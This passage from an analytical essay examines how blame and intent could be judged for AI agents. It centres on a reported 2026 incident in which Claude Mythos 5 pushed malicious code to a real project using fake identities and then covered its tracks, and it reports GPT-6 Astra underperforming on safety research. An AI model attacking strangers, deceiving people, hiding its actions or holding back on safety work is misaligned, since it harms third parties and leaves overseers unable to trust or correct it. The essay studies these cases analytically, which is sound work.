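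Suppose a driver kept going when braking would have cut the probability of a collision from 0.8 to 0.2, at an extra cost of 2. With N at 10, her degree of blameworthiness is 0.6 × 8/10, or 0.48. With N at 4, it is 0.6 × 2/4, or 0.30.

N can also change which action she is to blame for not taking. Suppose she could have slowed down slightly, reducing the probability to 0.5 at an extra cost of 0.5.

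| N | Braking | Slowing slightly | Degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 2.5 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

It is reasonable to blame an agent less when preventing the harm would have required a sacrifice, since few people would blame someone for refusing to give up his own life to save another person. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of this allowance, which is set by N, "somewhat subjective" and expect N to vary with the situation. If a court punished in proportion to the resulting degree of blame, its choice of N would partly determine the sentence.

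The court would also have to choose whose probabilities to use. A drunk driver may believe she is unlikely to hit anyone, and a doctor may think a drug is safe because he didn't read the warnings. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities the doctor should have had. This lets the measure cover negligence as well as recklessness, but people can disagree about what the agent should have known.

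### Why a high degree of blame does not show intent

If costs don't matter and the alternatives are the policies in the comparison set, the degree of blameworthiness is A − L, the amount by which the agent raised the probability of harm above the minimum. By this measure, the reckless driver in the car study is about three-quarters as blameworthy as the opportunistic hitter. A − L may be a fair measure of how dangerously each one drove, but it is weak evidence of what either was trying to do.

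The measure also has trouble with people who intend a harm but have little influence over whether it happens. If we ignore costs, Devin, who tried to blind his husband, would be six times as blameworthy with the strong chemical as with the weak one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a more extreme case, in which Jones poisons Smith, but if he hadn't, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. If Black was certain to succeed, Jones's degree of blameworthiness is zero, because Smith would have died anyway. They find this reasonable, and note that in real life nobody could be certain of Black's success. Still, most people would probably blame Jones for the murder even if they were sure Black would have succeeded.

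They therefore define intention separately. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. This condition is met if, with the outcome held fixed as the action would have left it, some alternative would have been at least as good for the agent.

Two drivers each know that driving on will cause a collision. The first wants an insurance payout worth 10 to her, and driving on costs her 1. If the collision were going to happen whatever she did, she would do better to brake to save the cost, so she intends the collision. The second is late for work. Arriving on time is worth 5 to her, and she would rather not hit anyone. If the collision were going to happen anyway, she would still drive on to get to work on time, so she doesn't intend the collision even though she knows she will cause it.

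The full definition also covers people with more than one aim. Otherwise, a driver who wanted both to collect the insurance payout and to arrive on time could escape a finding of intent, because either aim alone might be enough to make her drive on.

The definition always gives a yes-or-no answer, and a small difference in how much the agent values an outcome can still change it. Suppose arriving on time is worth 5 to a driver, driving on is in itself worth -1, and she would get a little pleasure from hitting the pedestrian. If she were going to arrive on time anyway, the collision would be her only remaining reason to drive on. She would do so if the pleasure was worth 1.1 but not if it was worth 0.9, so under the definition she intended the collision only in the first case.

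The answer can also depend on how an investigator describes the events. In one version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track, where hitting one man will stop it from killing five others. The person intends only to hit the man if the model treats hitting him and killing him as separate events, but intends his death if the model treats them as one. An investigator would have to make the same choice about a collision and the injury it causes. The test also requires knowing what the agent values, which is often what the investigator is trying to find out.

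Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave intention and blameworthiness as separate parts of moral responsibility because it isn't clear how to combine them. A court could use both by first deciding whether the agent intended the harm, then scaling the penalty for intended or unintended harm by how blameworthy the agent was.

### Decisions that still need a yes or no

Fines, damages and prison terms can vary by small amounts. Many American courts used to deny any compensation to an injured person who was even slightly at fault. Most US jurisdictions now reduce the compensation according to each side's share of the fault. Kolber gives this change as an example of a bumpy rule becoming smoother. Some assessments of AI systems take a middle course by sorting scores into several bands, which makes each jump smaller but creates more of them.

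Other decisions leave less room for scaling. A police officer either arrests someone or doesn't. Kolber thinks that if the law requires warrants only for less serious crimes, the line between felonies and misdemeanours is hard to improve on because officers can apply it easily, even though it is a crude guide to seriousness. A regulator also has to decide whether a driving program may stay on the road. The regulator could limit the program to low speeds or quiet streets while investigating, but would still need a rule for when to impose those limits and when to withdraw permission altogether.

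A finding of intent is hard to scale too. A tribunal can report a 52 per cent probability that a car was trying to hit a pedestrian, and might reasonably use it to set an insurance premium. But if blame requires belief, as Buchak argues, the tribunal has not blamed anyone until it says that the car was trying to hit her.

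## Judging intent in language-model agents

Cano Córdoba and colleagues could calculate a quotient for a car because they had a complete model of the crossing, with about 120,000 situations and three possible actions in each. Nobody has such a model for a language-model agent, a program in which a language model such as Claude or GPT works on a task by writing commands, reading the results and choosing what to do next. The agent's situation includes all the text it has read and written so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments, there are 10^5,000 possible texts of 1,000 fragments, and some agents can handle a million fragments.

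The investigator would also need to know how likely each result of each action was. For an agent with internet access, that includes how likely strangers were to reply to its emails in a given way. There is also no table of the agent's policy, so an investigator can find out what the agent would do in a situation only by running it in that situation.

Running the agent many times from the same point gives an estimate of A, the actual probability of the harm. H and L are much harder to estimate, because nobody can search all the allowed policies for the most dangerous and the safest. Researchers have proposed measures that don't need H and L, but the same threshold would mean something different on each one.

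### Testing whether the outcome was the reason

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) build on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention, which is based on whether an agent would have acted differently if its action had not affected the outcome. Under that definition, an agent could count as intending something it didn't believe it could influence. Ward and colleagues correct this by making intention depend on what the agent believes. For example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him that way.

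An investigator who can't see an agent's beliefs can change its situation and watch whether its behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with their definition of intent if the agent always finds the best action after such a change and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

Suppose an agent that has to retrieve a file attacks a stranger's software project on the way. The figures are invented.

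| What the investigator tells the agent | Runs with an attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 90% |
| It will get the file even if it leaves the project alone | 5% |
| The project will suffer the same damage even if it leaves the project alone | 90% |

The first guarantee prevents 85 of every 90 attacks, so the agent was attacking to get the file. The second makes no difference, so damaging the project wasn't its reason. Language models choose partly at random, so the investigator would need a cut-off for how large a drop in attacks shows intent. That cut-off would set how consistently an outcome had to affect the agent's choices before it counted as intended.

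The test can miss real intentions when an agent does not meet the condition of always finding the best action. The agent might disbelieve the guarantee, or carry on with a plan that no longer serves any purpose.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better an investigator can predict an agent's decisions by assuming that it has a certain goal. They consider agents at every level of competence, from random to perfect, and use the level that predicts best:

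goal-directedness = average log probability of the decisions, assuming the goal − average log probability, assuming random choice

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side, and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Using natural logarithms:

assuming the goal: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

assuming random choice: ln 0.5 = −0.69

goal-directedness = −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

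A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

An investigator can estimate this score from recordings, without the policy, but still has to define the decisions and the options. A language model can write almost anything, so the investigator would have to sort its output into a few categories, such as "attack", "ask for help" and "give up". The choice of categories could change the score.

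The maximum also rises with the number of decisions. To reach a threshold of 0.5 with one choice, the mouse would have to go to the cheese just over 95 per cent of the time. With ten such choices, 66 per cent would be enough. A fixed threshold would therefore be much easier to reach in a long task than in a short one, unless the investigator divided each score by its maximum.

A threshold on this score could also lead a tribunal to condemn the wrong agents. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would score 0.69, the same as one that always ran towards it, because its behaviour is just as predictable. If the goal were hitting pedestrians, the most careful driver could score as high as the one most determined to hit them. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for agents that do worse than chance, and a tribunal would have to make that change.

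The score is interpreted as the amount of evidence that the agent pursues the goal rather than acting at random. Few people accused of harming someone claim to have acted at random, so a tribunal would usually need to compare intent with recklessness instead.

### The Functional Intentionality Test

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a test that scores a system from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities:

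- purpose: whether it pursues a stable objective
- foresight: whether it anticipates consequences
- volition: whether it starts things without being asked
- temporal commitment: whether it persists over time and after interruptions
- coherence: whether its steps fit its aims

The average of the five scores gives an "intentionality level". The last column shows the total points needed if evaluators use whole numbers.

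| Average score | Level | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.0 | 0 | 0–4 |
| 1.0 to below 2.0 | 1 | 5–9 |
| 2.0 to below 3.0 | 2 | 10–14 |
| 3.0 to below 3.6 | 3 | 15–17 |
| 3.6 or above | 4 | 18–20 |

A one-point difference in one evaluator's rating can change a system's level. Chiappetta and Mahari estimate that a hypothetical contract-drafting system would score about 3.0, the bottom of level 3. If one evaluator gave it one point less for foresight, it would score 2.8 and drop to level 2.

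The average can also hide the foresight score, which matters most for fault. A system with no foresight and top marks for everything else would score 3.2, the same as one with 4 for foresight and 3 for everything else. A court would want to distinguish the two, because foresight separates knowledge and recklessness from negligence.

Chiappetta and Mahari call the cut-offs provisional and the test an unvalidated proposal. They don't yet know how closely different evaluators would agree, and a system might behave differently during testing.

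Even a validated version of the scale would not show that a system intended a particular harm, because it measures how well a system can pursue goals in general. A level 4 system might use its foresight and persistence for a harmless task such as filing tax returns. Chiappetta and Mahari propose using the levels to decide how closely people should supervise a system, for instance by requiring human approval for important actions. A threshold on the score suits that purpose, but a tribunal would be wrong to treat a high score as evidence of guilt.

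### The attack in July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well seven models could break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In ten of them, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs.

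When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. This is some evidence of a guilty mind, because a person who covers their tracks usually knows that others would object. But it is weaker evidence than it would be against a burglar, because deceiving imaginary defenders can be part of a hacking exercise.

The agent also had possible excuses. AISI had deliberately given it internet access and switched off its safety filters, and had not specifically told it not to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions ruled out the intended solution, although the agent also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. It referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In August, AISI could not say how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

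If the agent did believe that, it was in a similar position to Louis. It intended to get malicious code into the project as a means of reaching the data, but it did not intend to do this to a real person. The *Model Penal Code* treats a fact such as "the maintainer is real" as a circumstance of the offence. Even for an offence that requires purpose, the accused need only be aware that the circumstance exists, or believe or hope that it does. So the fault grade depends largely on what the agent believed about the maintainer.

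### Replaying the attack with different information

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this for AISI by replaying the attack. A long task can produce more text than a model can handle, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test or that the agent was on the real internet.

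The researchers let the model continue from each summary for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet. They ran 25 of these replays at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16. In separate runs, they gave the model the same information and asked whether the attack would harm a real person. The replays are counterfactual scenarios like those in the car study, but they vary what the agent has been told rather than the road or the pedestrian.

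With about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet with all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. That result would occur less than one time in twenty if its true rate of attack were below 89 per cent. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

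Anthropic ran its own replays. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of runs from one point in the record, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. This shows that the situation alone did not make an attack inevitable, but not what Mythos 5 was aiming at, because the other models' aims are also unknown.

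### Which grade of fault the replays support

Mythos 5 carried on after it learned that the maintainer was real, so an honest mistake is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the replays give little reason to think that it wanted to hurt anyone. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it had first tried to solve the challenge by permitted means. It is more like the impatient car that Judson and colleagues describe than the one that looks for crashes. An investigator could test whether it only wanted the data by offering it a permitted route to the data just before the attack. If so, it would probably take that route.

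The table shows the grade that each result supports.

| Result | Grade supported | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| It continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications | Purpose, as to compromising the project | It may have thought the project was part of the exercise |
| It attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that a real person would be harmed | Knowledge | The answers and the attacks came from separate runs |
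| It raised the possibility of real harm, then dismissed it | Recklessness | It may have sincerely believed its reasons for dismissing it |
| It attacked without mentioning real harm | Negligence | It may have recognised the risk without writing about it |

In the replays, Järviniemi and colleagues could read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out what to do. In one run, Mythos 5 wrote that it was on a public website and should be careful, then added that the set-up was "presumably staged". A person who thought this and went ahead might well be judged reckless. But depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs with an attack included any explicit reasoning about real harm.

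The evidence that the models knew they would cause harm is weaker than it first appears. A model that answers a direct question correctly may not consider that question while doing another task. The results also depend on how the question is worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they answered that a real person would be harmed. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three of them, including Mythos 5.

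The actual attack is harder to judge than the replays with many clarifications, because nobody had told the agent that the maintainer was real. Without clarifications, Mythos 5 usually did not say that the attack was harmful and out of scope. A finding of knowledge would therefore rest mostly on scenarios that never happened. Recklessness is easier to support, because the agent was on the open internet and had many signs that it was dealing with strangers.

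### Whether the model believed its own excuse

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a high probability that something is true counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is false. Someone who carefully avoids asking what is in a suitcase can therefore count as knowing that it contains drugs. Under the same rule, a judgment about what Mythos 5 knew would depend heavily on whether its claims about simulated people reflected a belief.

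Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached whatever conclusion allowed it to continue. They asked several models whether the maintainer was real and looked for 15 kinds of bad argument in the answers. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so the maintainer must be an AI agent planted for the test. Many human programmers use such files, so the researchers considered the file equally consistent with a human maintainer, which means its likelihood ratio is 1. Other arguments were circular. In one, the model reasoned that the exercise must have a solution, that attacking the maintainer was the only one it had found, and that the maintainer must therefore be part of the exercise.

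Two findings favour the researchers' explanation. Mythos 5 gave more of these bad arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Every one of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In runs with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 also became more likely to answer that the maintainer was simulated as the task went on, although the evidence didn't justify the change.

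A simpler possibility is that Mythos 5 generally tended to assume that it was in a simulation, whether or not this helped it. A further experiment could distinguish the two explanations by making the task easier if the people involved were real, for example because only a real expert could supply a missing password. A model that reasoned towards whatever suited the task should then start to make bad arguments that the people were real. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about causes is fairly indirect, partly because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

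Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covered four other incidents, in which Claude had a much better excuse. Evaluators had told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected it to the real internet by mistake. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic still found that Mythos 5's reasoning had the same bias towards treating real targets as simulated.

### Comparing models across 100 scenarios

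Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Developer | Model | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
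| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

An investigator could use these figures to calculate a rough quotient, with other models as the comparison set. The lowest rate is 0 and the highest is 60 per cent, so Mythos 5 would score 1 and GPT-6 Astra would score 32 / 60, or 0.53. If a ninth model, built by another company, were then tested and attacked every time, Mythos 5's score would fall to 0.60 and GPT-6 Astra's to 0.32. At a threshold of 0.75, adding that model would reverse a finding of intent against Mythos 5, even though Mythos 5's own behaviour had not changed.

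A low rate isn't always a sign of good aims. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 held back, the main reason they gave was that the attack would be impractical. Most of the others mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. An agent that couldn't have carried out an attack shows little about its aims by not attempting one, so practical obstacles have the same effect as low agency in the car study.

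Models may also behave well because they suspect a test. In only 2 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). Newer Anthropic models considered this much more often and attacked much less. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they had noticed the test.

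GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its attacks are weaker evidence of what it would do to a real person. However, Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the attacks were outside its instructions. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if a model says that it is in a simulation, a claim Mythos 5 also made when dealing with a real maintainer.

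### A gap across many runs

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that, on matched coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as research into making AI more capable, but only about 10 per cent when it presented the work as safety research. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap. The drop was associated with GPT-6 Astra's ethical doubts about the work, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

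With 100 independent items under each description, a gap of six points could easily arise by chance. With 1,000, the same gap would be about four standard errors and very hard to attribute to chance. So a large enough test can show convincingly that the description affects the model's work.

A higher failure rate on items presented as safety research would be very little evidence about why the model failed any one of them. The model fails 90 of every 100 such items, and it would have failed about 84 of them without that description. If the description only ever makes the model do worse, it accounts for about 6 of the 90 failures, or 7 per cent. An investigator who picked one failed item and accused the model of holding back would probably be wrong.

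Mythos 5's replays support a much stronger conclusion about individual runs, because telling the model not to attack reduced the attack rate from 100 to 12 per cent. In at least 88 of every 100 runs without that instruction, the model would not have attacked if it had been told not to.

Details from a single run can also be more informative than the average gap. OpenAI's staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. A model trying its best would have little reason to do either, though it might have misjudged a solution or been confused about an obstacle. To test whether it was deliberately holding back, an investigator could restart the run from just before the model gave up, change only the description of the research, and see whether it finished the work.

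### The case for stricter standards

Researchers say an AI system is scheming when it secretly pursues aims that its developers don't share. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. Some of the ape researchers became convinced that their animals were using signs to form sentences. Later analysis found that one chimpanzee, Nim, copied much of his signing from his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming risks similar mistakes by relying on anecdotes, leaving out control conditions, working without a clear theory and describing behaviour in terms that assume a human-like mind.

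By these standards, the incident alone was an anecdote. The replays were a considerable improvement because they varied the information systematically, repeated each condition and compared several models. "Motivated reasoning" is still a description borrowed from human psychology, and the experiment with reversed incentives would be a useful control. Another weakness is that the researchers used one of Anthropic's models, Opus 5, to run the simulations and classify the results, including its own. Independent human ratings of a sample would help show how many of the classifications were right.

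The argument for strict standards is strongest for claims about a model's goals. A false claim of scheming could mislead other researchers and make the public less likely to believe a true one. It could also lead engineers to look for a hidden goal when the real problem was a badly written instruction.

### Acting before the cause is clear

AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, before it knew what Mythos 5 had believed. By August it was introducing tighter controls on internet access, along with monitoring that could block an agent's actions as they happened. These measures work equally well whether an agent is malicious, reckless or confused, so using them doesn't require a finding of intent.

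They also need much less certainty than punishment does, for the same reason that a regulator could suspend a driving program on modest suspicion. An evaluator who required proof of scheming before acting would be setting the threshold too high for the decision.

Retraining a model calls for more care than restricting its internet access, because the right change depends on what caused the behaviour. Developers need to train a model to consider harm if it never does, but to reason more honestly if it explains the danger away. Repeating the test that exposed the problem may not show whether the retraining worked, because the model may do better only by recognising the test.

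### Who would be held culpable

An AI system can't be penalised, and Chiappetta and Mahari warn of an "attribution failure" in which there is nobody else to hold liable. The developer may not have had the state of mind that the offence requires, and the user may have been too far removed from the decision. Proving that the agent acted with purpose wouldn't solve this, since it wouldn't show that the developer shared that purpose.

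They propose making the duty to supervise a system grow with its intentionality level. If lawmakers adopted such duties, a court would not have to decide what the system intended. It could ask the much easier question of whether the company had provided the supervision that the system's level required. But a company penalised for giving a system scoring 3.6 supervision that would have been acceptable for one scoring 3.4 could fairly ask why the line was there, and nobody has yet done the research needed to answer.

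The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin suggested a broader approach in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). They would hold the people who design, deploy and use AI to objective standards. These could include a duty of reasonable care, strict liability (which requires no fault) or a presumption that people intend the foreseeable consequences of what they do. The first two are easier to defend, because the presumption resembles the rule in *DPP v Smith*, which English law abandoned for treating carelessness as intent.

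There is no sign that AISI or Anthropic aimed to harm the maintainer in the July incident, or knew that an attack was practically certain. AISI says that it had accepted the risks of open internet access for earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. That is closer to negligence than to recklessness. AISI also describes its set-up as common practice at the time, so its conduct might not meet even the *Model Penal Code*'s standard for negligence, which requires a gross deviation from reasonable care. Anthropic's culpability would depend on what it knew, or should have known, about the model's behaviour when it supplied the model for testing.

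The same set-up would be harder to excuse now. Anyone who has read the two organisations' reports and still gives Mythos 5 a difficult hacking task, with open internet access and nobody watching, knows the risk to strangers. If the agent then attacked someone, a court could find the person who assigned the task reckless without deciding anything about the agent's intent.
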